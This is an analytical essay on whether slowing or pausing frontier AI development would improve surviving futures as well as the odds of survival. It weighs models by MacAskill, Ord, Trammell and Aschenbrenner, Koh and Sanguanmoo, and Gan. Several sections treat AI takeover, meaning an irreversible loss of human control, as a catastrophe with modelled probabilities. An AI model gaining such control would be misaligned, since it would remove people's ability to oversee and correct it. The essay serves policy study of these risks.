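# Whether slowing AI development improves the quality of the futures in which humanity survives

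## What it means for a slowdown to improve the future beyond survival

A slowdown in AI development is any deliberate reduction in the pace at which companies and governments build frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. A pause is a slowdown that stops this development completely for a stated period. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter quoted in TIME that month asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By late 2026, some heads of AI companies were also calling for slower progress. They used the term "pacing" for a slowdown in which development continues under limits.

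The main reason for most of these appeals is survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty because they fear that superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task, could cause human extinction if developers build it too early. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues mainly that developers need time to make their systems safe. He briefly adds that society would also gain time to deliberate publicly about how it uses AI.

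That aside contains a separate claim, that a slower transition to superintelligence would lead to a better future even if humanity would have survived a faster one. Legislatures, courts, public debate and moral thinking would have more time to adapt. A slowdown could save humanity but leave it with a mediocre future, do little for survival but greatly improve what comes after, or help either survival or the quality of the future while damaging the other.

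### Chance of survival and quality given survival

A surviving future is one in which humanity neither goes extinct nor permanently loses control to AI. S is the probability of a surviving future, and F is the average value of surviving futures, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) calls these Surviving and Flourishing and argues that work to raise F deserves roughly the same priority as work to raise S.

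Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), from the research organisation that published MacAskill's essays, derives the model behind that argument. The expected value of the future splits into two parts:

EV = S × EV(given survival) + (1 − S) × EV(given no survival)

Forethought assigns a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to the best feasible future, which it places at the 99.99th percentile of one's own estimates of how well things could go. Many people would deny that a world run by misaligned AI is worth exactly nothing, so Forethought counts any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero as a failure to survive. The second part of the sum is then close to zero, which leaves EV ≈ S × F. This simplification assumes that almost all value lies in the far future, that nobody can now change the odds of surviving later centuries, and that F is positive. If surviving futures were bad on average, raising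 S would do harm.

MacAskill illustrates the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, figures close to his own views.

| Case | S | F | S × F | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| No risk to survival | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Best feasible future whenever humanity survives | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Modest rise in quality | 80% | 12.5% | 10% | 2 points |

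On these numbers, raising F from 10% to 12.5% does as much good as removing every risk to survival. Raising F to 100% would gain 72 points, while raising S to 100% would gain 2, a ratio of 36 to 1. This ratio depends heavily on the starting values. Forethought estimates that the quality problem is only 1.9 times as large as the survival problem if S is 65% and F is 50%, but 9,801 times as large if S is 99% and F is 1%. A large potential gain is also no evidence that anyone knows how to achieve it, and MacAskill calls this doubt about tractability the strongest argument against his view.

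A slowdown may change both S and F. MacAskill puts S at 80% and F at 10%. If a slowdown raised S to 85%, a fall in F to about 9.4% would cancel the whole gain. The effect on quality therefore matters even to someone who supports a slowdown purely for safety.

F is also an average, so it can mislead about the futures that averting a catastrophe would save. Forethought imagines a world that is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. Anyone who learns that their efforts averted a catastrophe should then be 95% confident that they live in the badly run world, and expect a future worth only 1.9% of the best feasible one. Forethought concedes that riskier worlds could instead have better futures, but thinks this less likely.

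The same figures show why judging a slowdown by F alone is misleading. With the risks as given, surviving futures have an average value of about 12%. Removing all the risk lowers that average to 10%, only because more of the badly run worlds survive. No world has become worse. The relevant comparison is between a world that would have survived anyway and the same world with extra time.

### How a surviving future could still be poor

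An F of 10% need not describe a miserable world. *Better Futures*, a series of essays by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (MacAskill 2025), defines a future as worth 10% if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The series describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth and beyond it, and argues that even this could fall far short of the best feasible future.

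Autocracy is the clearest case. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a scenario in which Stalin could copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s. Copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army, and only outside interference would have ended the regime.

Digital minds (AI systems or other computer-based minds that may have experiences and interests of their own) could come to far outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as software, their owners may run them for a task and shut them down afterwards, whatever those minds might want. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see a danger in giving digital minds full voting rights, because they could multiply quickly and outvote humans on everything. That would be a disaster if human values have some special importance.

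Resources could be badly distributed if whoever reached other star systems first owned them, because a handful of people could end up holding nearly everything that anyone will ever be able to use. Dividing resources equally among everyone alive at the time might also fail if some recipients squandered their share or used it to do harm.

The last case is a moral error that nobody notices. People might fill the future with minds that are permanently blissful but have no knowledge, friendship or autonomy. If those goods matter in themselves, this future would lack almost everything of value, yet its inhabitants would have no reason to complain. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite slavery and the subjugation of women as precedents whose wrongness was often not obvious at the time, even to the victims.

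How much such errors lower F depends on how they combine. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of many factors, so one bad failure can greatly reduce the total even if everything else goes well. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, gives the example of ten factors at 90% each, which multiply to about 35%. If the factors add up instead, a single flaw lowers F much less, so F starts nearer its maximum and a slowdown can improve it less. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view is not intuitively obvious. Someone who thinks abundance and personal freedom are nearly enough will find 10% far too low.

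### Path dependence and lock-in

An improvement in F must last to matter much. A common objection to work on the long-run future is that the effects of present choices fade as later generations undo or forget them.

Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events or choices on later outcomes. Lock-in is the point after which people can no longer realistically change a set of values or institutions. Entrenchment makes present institutions or values harder to change, but not to the point of lock-in. Forethought uses a more exact definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: before the moment of lock-in, there is notable uncertainty about how some feature of society will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely. Under this definition, there is no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence, and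 society can keep changing after lock-in. For example, whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligence might settle a great deal about the long run, even if the winner's system of government kept changing.

In the past, rulers died, their successors held other values, and institutions drifted from their founders' aims. Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove these limits. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution and give it authority over all police and military machines. The same power could store copies of the system in many places and use the original to check that later versions had kept to their goals. Societies also change their views partly through cohort replacement, in which older generations die and younger ones take their place. This could stop working if people can choose the values of the minds they create,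 because the new generation may then repeat the opinions of the old.

Forethought expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is a personal judgement, not a measurement. Still, the argument shows a specific way a slowdown could affect F. People could use the extra years to improve the values and institutions in force when lock-in comes. A slowdown could also make things worse if those years mainly entrench whoever already holds power.

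### Better by what standard

Whether one surviving future is better than another depends on the standard used to judge them. One possible standard is present human preferences, by which a future is good to the extent that it gives people what they now want. Nick Bostrom uses a similar standard in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers when superintelligence should arrive from the point of view of people who already exist, and sets the impersonal perspective aside. On a standard like his, the death of a person waiting for a cure counts heavily against delay, while it counts far less in a sum over everyone who will ever live.

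A second candidate is what people would prefer if they had more knowledge and more time to reflect. MacAskill uses it so that readers who reject moral realism, the view that there are facts about value independent of what anyone thinks, can still accept his argument. They can replace the idea of a correct moral view with the preferences they would reach through some ideal process of reflection.

The remaining candidate, impartial welfare, is how well lives go regardless of who lives them, including animals and digital minds. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some say it is good experiences, some say it is satisfied desires, and some also include goods such as friendship and knowledge. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that these theories have similar practical implications today but would diverge sharply in a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds.

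Whether a slowdown improves the future can depend on the standard used to judge it. Forethought remarks that people might deny AI systems any welfare rights out of self-interest, even where granting them would be right in the long term. A slowdown that put AI policy firmly under public control could then satisfy present preferences but do poorly by the standard of impartial welfare. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett objects to privileging human preferences at all. The standards also differ in what evidence is available. Surveys can measure present preferences, and experiments on deliberation can provide evidence about reflective preferences, but nobody can observe the welfare of minds that do not yet exist.

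MacAskill avoids the disagreement by aiming for what he calls viatopia, a condition from which society could steer itself towards a very good future without first having to know what that future is. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, options would stay open and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. One version is the long reflection, a proposed period of secure deliberation about values before humanity makes irreversible choices. For someone who accepts this aim, a slowdown improves the future if it brings society closer to viatopia.

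### Kinds and lengths of slowdown

Proposed slowdowns differ in length by a factor of hundreds, and the stated length can be a poor guide to the resulting delay. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the effect of several measures with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit where he works. The model's median estimate was that delaying one pretraining run, the long first stage of a model's training, by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days if other research continued, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low.

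If companies had to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and the rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

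Such waiting periods affect the intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research. Brobin says that MacAskill's own list of ways to improve the future includes slowing this explosion, and that a country would need either a large lead or an agreement with its competitors to do this.

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risks if developers spend the time on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects a stop or pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, so he wants an immediate pause on AI research and development, followed by an international deal.

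In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 while weaker AI continues to advance under joint controls. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with no fixed end date. It would halt dangerous research until that research can proceed without catastrophic risk, which could take decades, but people could still use current, safe applications.

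Some proposals would restrict only certain types of AI system. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents a ban on superintelligence as an alternative to slowing AI down, because developers could keep building controllable tools for health, energy and education. Such a ban would still slow frontier AI development.

Whether existing models stay in use during a delay affects F as well as safety. If only the training of stronger models slows, the public keeps living with existing ones, and courts and legislatures keep getting cases to learn from. If deployment stops too, they all have the same amount of time but much less experience to work with.

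### Three positions on the value of extra time

Supporters of a long slowdown say time improves F because people can use it to prepare institutions, share out power and benefits, and think before making choices they cannot undo. One of them, Plan A co-writer Daniel Kokotajlo, argues that delay lets society get ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he lists avoiding concentrated power among the purposes of the extra decade.

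The opposing position is that delay lowers F, because governments and companies use the time to strengthen their hold and prevailing moral views become more entrenched. A third position is that delay leaves F roughly unchanged, because the same transition happens later under much the same conditions.

Even a sympathetic account of Plan A gives some support to both rivals. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of the plan's text, warns that fully stopping the spread of better chips and algorithms could require measures that seem authoritarian, and that an agreement left idle for fifty years would probably collapse, leaving the world where it began. The post favours a delay of decades at most, with a programme of work to finish before the agreement fails.

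## Models of when a delay is worth its cost

A slowdown affects the chance of survival, S, and the quality of surviving futures, F. It also has a separate drawback, because whatever is good about the future arrives later. To judge a delay, one has to put all three effects on the same scale.

### The future as an area under a curve

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents the future as a curve. Time runs along the horizontal axis, starting now. The height of the curve, v, is the value that humanity achieves per year at each moment. If humanity lasts for τ years, the total value of its future, V, is the area under the curve, which equals the average height v̄ times the duration:

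V = v̄ × τ

The framework requires that value can be added up, at least roughly, and assigned to particular times. Many ethical theories allow this, but some do not, such as the view that a future is as good as the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. The framework also leaves out personal freedoms and unbreakable rules that matter for reasons other than value. Ord gives a year in the distant future the same weight as this year, citing experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when others, such as future generations, received benefits.

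Ord then compares several simple changes to the curve. A delay moves the whole curve to the right. An enhancement multiplies the curve's height by the same factor at every moment, for example because better values guide humanity from then on. A lasting rise in F is an enhancement.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that a delay of d years postpones all progress equally, and that humanity's end date does not move. Humanity then spends d extra years at today's level of value, v₀, and loses d years at the level it would have reached by the end, v_τ. The loss is approximately

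(v_τ − v₀) × d

This formula does not include the duration of the future. By contrast, an enhancement of 1% gains 0.01 × v̄ × τ, which grows with the duration. For example, if one year at today's level counts as 1, a million-year future with nearly every year at 100 times that level is worth about 100 million. A one-year delay reduces that total by 99, or about a millionth. A lasting 1% improvement adds a million, roughly 10,000 times as much as the delay loses.

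A delay could be a gain rather than a loss, depending on what eventually ends humanity, as Ord (2024) shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. If the cause is external, such as an asteroid or the sun burning out, a delay doesn't change the end date and the formula above applies. But if humanity ends itself, for example by discovering a technology that soon leads to extinction, delaying all progress would delay the end too. Humanity would gain d years at today's level and lose nothing, so the delay would be worth v₀ × d. In one of Ord's examples, the final years are ten times as good as present ones. Advancing all progress is then good in expectation if the end date has more than a 10% chance of being fixed, and delaying it is good only if that chance is below 10%.

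Both calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape, as it would if a delay only postponed the same transition. A slowdown in frontier AI could change the shape, because courts, legislatures and moral debate could continue at their usual pace while AI development slowed. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress", and treats it as a separate kind of intervention, which needs its own argument. A slowdown that raised F would be an intervention of this kind, because it would combine a small shift of the curve to the right with a lasting gain in height.

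Ord's test for such a gain is that the improvement would never have happened otherwise. If societies would have given digital minds legal protection thirty years later anyway, an earlier reform gains only those thirty years of protection. Ord thinks improvements in values shortly before a lock-in are among the most likely to pass this test, because later generations could not have made them.

Ord models a permanent slowdown in progress differently, by stretching the curve along the time axis. If the end date is fixed, the loss from stretching grows with the length of the future, provided that its final years would be better than its average ones.

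### The break-even condition

Let S and F stand for their values without a slowdown, and S′ and F′ for their values with one. Let c be the share of value that humanity loses by waiting. The expected value of the future is S × F without the slowdown and S′ × F′ × (1 − c) with it. Dividing the second expression by the first gives the condition for a delay to pay:

(S′/S) × (F′/F) × (1 − c) > 1

F′ must leave out the loss from lateness, or the calculation counts that loss twice. The condition also assumes that F is positive.

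Suppose a slowdown lowers S from 80% to 79%, F starts at 10% and c is close to zero. S′/S is then 0.9875, so F′ must exceed 10% ÷ 0.9875, or about 10.13%. A rise in quality of about 0.13 percentage points would therefore offset a one-point fall in survival. The required rise is small because it is proportional to F, which starts low. If F started at 50%, it would have to reach 50.63%.

The table gives the value of F′ at which a slowdown breaks even, starting from S at 80% and F at 10%.

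| Share of value lost by waiting (c) | S falls to 79% | S stays at 80% | S rises to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 10.13% | 10.00% | 9.41% |
| 3% | 10.44% | 10.31% | 9.70% |
| 10% | 11.25% | 11.11% | 10.46% |
| 25% | 13.50% | 13.33% | 12.55% |
| 50% | 20.25% | 20.00% | 18.82% |

The right value of c depends mostly on whose interests count and for how long. In the million-year example above, c is about one millionth for a one-year delay and one ten-thousandth for a century. Someone who discounts value itself by 3% a year would put c at about 3% for a one-year delay and about 25% for ten years. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* bases its analysis on the interests of people now alive. For them, c can be much larger, because some of them would die before the benefits arrived. People who agree about how a slowdown affects S and F can therefore disagree about whether to have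 one.

### Risks that continue during the wait

A slowdown could lower S through dangers unrelated to superintelligence. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies Bostrom's 2014 distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as the risk of nuclear war, accumulates for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and does not accumulate. A superintelligence might be able to prevent all further existential risks, so delaying it could leave humanity exposed to state risks for longer.

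A ten-year delay would cause the fall from 80% to 79% if each extra year carried about a 0.13% chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects, and if nothing else changed. Natural dangers are far too small to produce this risk, since Ord puts natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century. It would have to come from human activity, such as war or engineered pandemics.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2025) model how the speed of technological progress affects existential risk. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. To find the cumulative risk, X, they multiply the yearly risk at each level by the time spent there and add up the results. The chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−X). Slower progress means more time at each level and therefore more cumulative risk. If technology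 stopped for good at a level that carried any risk, a catastrophe would eventually be certain. But if cumulative risk is infinite anyway, a temporary change of speed makes no difference.

The result can reverse if safety policy improves with time rather than with technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk equals the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². Technology grows as (1 + t)^k. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If k is above 1, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Slower technology is safer in this example because it gives policy time to catch up. Supporters of a slowdown usually assume something like this case.

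Trammell and Aschenbrenner doubt that policy would ignore technology in this way. In their model, a planner can give up consumption for safety, and gives up more as society grows richer because extra consumption matters less. Faster expected growth also makes the future more worth protecting. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive" and may easily be high. This part of their case depends on safety policy being set well. It also concerns technology as a whole, so it counts more against a general slowdown than against a slowdown of frontier AI alone, during which work on vaccines and other protections could continue.

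Slowing down may or may not reduce the risks that come from the act of developing new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If the yearly risk rises in proportion to the speed of progress, going slower spreads the same total risk over more years. If it rises more than proportionally, slower development is safer, all else being equal.

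### How a slowdown can lower F without making any world worse

As in Forethought's example of well-run and badly run worlds, a slowdown can raise S but lower F by saving more of the badly run ones. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates.

In a hypothetical set of 100 possible worlds, 60 are well governed, and all of these survive with a value of 0.20 each. The other 40 are badly governed, and only 20 of them survive, with a value of 0.05 each. A slowdown lets 10 more of the badly governed worlds survive and changes nothing else.

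| | Without slowdown | With slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Well-governed survivors | 60 at 0.20 | 60 at 0.20 |
| Badly governed survivors | 20 at 0.05 | 30 at 0.05 |
| Total value | 13 | 13.5 |
| Average value of survivors (F) | 0.1625 | 0.15 |

The slowdown has raised total value by 0.5, because ten worlds that would have been worth nothing are now worth 0.05 each, but anyone who looked only at F would conclude that it had done harm. Conversely, a policy that destroyed 10 of the 20 badly governed survivors would raise F to about 0.179 but lower total value to 12.5.

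The break-even condition avoids this mistake if it includes both ratios. S rises from 80% to 90%, a factor of 1.125, and F is multiplied by about 0.923. The product is about 1.04, which is above 1, so the slowdown is worthwhile.

F can also fall when a slowdown improves governance. If the slowdown in the example raised the value of each well-governed world from 0.20 to 0.21, total value would reach 14.1, but F would be only about 0.157, lower than without the slowdown. The improvement would show only in the average for the 80 worlds that survive either way, which would rise from 0.1625 to 0.17.

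### Slowing down to keep the option of stopping

The break-even condition treats a slowdown as a single decision, but governments and companies could learn during a delay and change course. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this possibility. It assumes that a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and that nobody knows which at the start. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale it up, and can never scale it back down. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also care too little about harm to others, or capture too much of the gain if the technology turns out well.

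People learn about the technology by doing, because larger systems reveal effects that smaller ones do not, and by waiting, because some effects of existing systems take time to appear. Learning by doing risks a harmful step that nobody can undo, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

An example with invented numbers shows why restraint can be worthwhile even though it delays benefits. A technology runs for up to two periods. It yields 1 per period if it is beneficial and −1 if it is harmful, and it has a 60% chance of being beneficial. Scaling up at once has an expected value of 0.2 per period, or 0.4 in total. If society waits for one period, learns the truth and goes ahead only if the technology is beneficial, the expected value is 0.6. Waiting is better whenever the chance of a beneficial technology is below two thirds.

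Waiting has this advantage only if society learns the truth during the delay and someone is willing and able to stop development if the news is bad. If only further scaling can reveal the truth, society learns nothing by waiting. If development would resume even after bad news, waiting yields just 0.2, and society would have done better to start at once.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that changes as new information arrives, gives society the highest guaranteed payoff in their model. The guarantee holds whatever the company's preferences within the model's allowed range, and however much more the company learns than the regulator. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to replace later.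 A company that moves more slowly than the cap doesn't weaken the guarantee, because its restraint keeps open the option of halting later.

Koh and Sanguanmoo come closer to the question of quality in an extension of the model, where a harmful technology can become beneficial over time as society builds institutions, passes laws or finds technical fixes. They assume that this change never becomes easier as the technology grows larger. Waiting then allows time for the change as well as for learning, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy.

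How strict the limit should be depends on numbers that the model does not provide, and some values could even make faster development the better choice. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the 2023 call for a six-month pause premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal.

### When a month of delay reduces danger

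*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), quantifies the timing of a delay. In his model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan notes that others give much lower estimates of the risk, including median answers of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

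Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a cumulative hazard of H means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.386. Part of the hazard comes from operating the current model and part from advancing to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both.

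A pause stops the advance but not the danger from the model already in use. Its value per month is

(safety knowledge gained in a month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of waiting

At the start of the period, a month of safety research at the usual rate adds 0.0861 units of knowledge, which removes about 8.3% of all later hazard. Waiting that month adds only 0.0024 of hazard, because the first model is relatively safe. A one-month pause would therefore save about 0.117 of cumulative hazard (0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.0024), raising the chance of getting through the period from 25% to about 28%.

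The value of a one-month pause falls as development proceeds and turns negative at month 15.9. By then the model in use is itself dangerous, and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The turning point depends on what the company does during the pause. If it moves its capability research budget into safety, a one-month pause at the start saves 0.255, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If it gives all its computing power to customers, pausing is worthwhile only until month 14.8.

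These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan assumed that this regime was equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, and chose the productivity of safety research so that such a pause would cut the risk by the same amount. The 0.117 is therefore mostly that judgement expressed in another unit. Delay is also worth less when the risk is lower. If the full-speed risk were 10% and safety research equally productive, a month at the start would save only about 0.009.

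Delaying a pause can make it more effective. Gan considers a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final models. In that case, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Starting then cuts the risk by 47.9 percentage points, modestly more than the 44.8 points from starting immediately. If safety research achieved nothing, some slowdowns would increase the risk. One rule that stretches development from 18 months to 30 would raise it by 5.4 points, because people would be exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

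Gan also estimates what customers lose. Under one policy, the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows the original development path one year late, with all spare computing power still going to safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in Gan's central case. The 13% could serve as c for someone who cares only about those five years, but the same loss is negligible over Ord's timescales.

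### From danger to quality

Gan's model measures danger but not how good the surviving futures are. A world in which a dictator keeps AI under control counts as a success, just as a world with fair institutions and widely shared power does. Gan reports the value of AI services alongside the risk but does not combine the two.

The break-even condition shows how a measure of quality could join the measure of danger. If survival means getting through Gan's 18 months, S equals e^(−H), so the hazard that a delay saves is the logarithm of S′/S. The condition becomes

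hazard saved + ln(F′/F) + ln(1 − c) > 0

A one-month pause at the start of Gan's scenario saves about 0.11. With c near zero, F could fall from 10% to about 8.9% before the pause stopped being worthwhile, so safety dominates the decision at this point. But the saving falls to zero at month 15.9, and after that a pause is worthwhile only if it raises F enough to offset the added danger. Quality also matters more to the decision for people who think the danger is low. If the full-speed risk is 10%, a fall in F from 10% to 9.9% would cancel the benefit of the first month.

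To estimate F′, a modeller would have to specify how the worth of the future depends on the institutions and values in force at lock-in. The model would need a rate at which extra time improves those institutions and values, corresponding to Gan's safety knowledge. It would also need a rate at which waiting makes them worse, for example because a government or company uses the time to gather power. This rate would correspond to the hazard of keeping a dangerous model in use.

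The timing of the delay would also affect quality. If institutions find it harder to repair AI's harms once it operates at a large scale, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, early months of delay are worth the most. If courts and legislatures learn mainly from capable systems already in use, later months could be worth more, as Gan finds for safety research that grows more productive. Neither model provides the rates needed to choose between these cases, or to tell whether a month of delay raises F at all.

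## The case that extra time improves the outcome

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the fullest argument that extra time would improve institutions and values before lock-in. AI may compress many decades of technological change into a few years, but it can't speed up elections, courts and treaty talks much. Some of the choices people make in those years will last, so slower change should mean fewer lasting choices made badly.

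MacAskill and Moorhouse say that rapid progress creates particular problems because people struggle to keep up, though they do not say it is worse than slow progress overall. Slowing the intelligence explosion is only one of the preparations they suggest.

### A century of change in a decade

The prediction of compressed change comes from comparing growth rates. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year worldwide. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the research work AI systems could do was growing about 25-fold a year. Companies' computing power for running models was growing roughly 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it could do about ten times as much work as a year earlier. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI contributes little to research, but once AI systems do as much research as humans, the total grows at close to the AI rate.

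Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries become harder to find and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold in ten years to produce a century of progress at recent rates. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches human effort, it grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

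The margin is large, but the estimate assumes that AI labour can replace nearly all human research labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than drug development, where trials take time. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not once AI matches human researchers, unless countries agree to slow down.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates rapid progress by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this version, scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different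 and much riskier.

### Why institutions would fall behind

If everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. The danger comes from uneven acceleration, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Political terms and most treaty negotiations last for years, and people need years of training before they can make good decisions in an unfamiliar field. If a century of technological change took a decade, a US president would face forty years' worth of it in a single term.

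Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives an example of how long agreements take. Governments created Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network, under interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these came into force four years after that. If technology had advanced at ten times its usual pace, those nine years would have brought ninety years' worth of change.

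### From haste to lasting mistakes

Haste matters more when mistakes are hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse are most worried about choices that would be hard to reverse, such as adopting a constitution for a global government that has AI systems to enforce it.

Poor choices can also persist without AI. MacAskill points out that researchers have known for decades about voting methods better than plurality rule, under which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins. Hardly any major institution has adopted them, because new voting rules change who holds power.

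In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but not after it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* disputes both that society is now relatively malleable and that history moves from "early plasticity" to "later rigidity". If the critic is right, people have less power to shape the future now than MacAskill suggests, and later generations may have more power to correct it. Either would weaken the case for slowing down.

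The conclusion also depends on decisions improving with time. Robert Kennedy's remark is evidence that days are better than hours in a crisis, but not that ten years are better than five for writing a constitution. A slowdown must also delay technology more than it delays institutions, so it won't help if parliaments respond by putting off their own work.

MacAskill thinks slowing the intelligence explosion would delay many pivotal moments at once. This helps because nobody has to know beforehand which moments will matter. A treaty on space or a law on AI rights can protect only against a problem that someone has foreseen, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think most future technologies may be ones nobody has yet imagined.

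The strain on institutions comes from the peak speed of change, so someone could accept this whole argument and still oppose slowing AI today. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier as one way to stretch it out. Faster work on algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later, when AI systems take over the research.

MacAskill sees two obstacles to slowing the explosion itself. Two rival countries may each race for fear that the other will, and governments would struggle to enforce limits on software research. He still thinks most leaders, including those of the United States and China, would want to slow a very rapid explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. Spying would also make cheating hard to hide, so each country could restrain itself as long as the other did. Physical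 growth is easier to limit than software, for example through an agreed cap on new chips or power stations per year.

### Building capacity and settling the law

Governments could use extra time to become more capable. In 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, American and British civil servants in sensitive posts could not easily use the best AI models available to the public. To fix this, a government has to revise its security rules, negotiate confidentiality agreements with AI companies and train its staff. If models improve greatly in the meantime, officials stay behind the companies they are supposed to oversee. A slowdown would let them catch up, provided they kept working on the problem.

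Legislatures and courts could use the time to settle questions that existing law hardly covers, such as what rights digital minds should have. A right to life designed for humans fits a digital mind badly, because the mind can split into several copies and someone can restart it from a saved version after it has shut down. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that have objected to being reloaded. They also consider rights to own property, make contracts and sue humans for harm. Some of these rights could make it easier for AI systems to gain power, so a legislature would have to weigh the welfare of digital minds against safety.

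Some decisions about AI rights may come soon. MacAskill notes that corporations already have legal personality, and that there may be economic reasons to give capable AI agents similar rights. He fears that people will get used to owning AI systems outright and not want to give up an arrangement that benefits them. Debate could prevent this, but only if it happened before people got used to ownership. A slowdown that left millions of AI agents in use under today's law might give people more time to get used to it.

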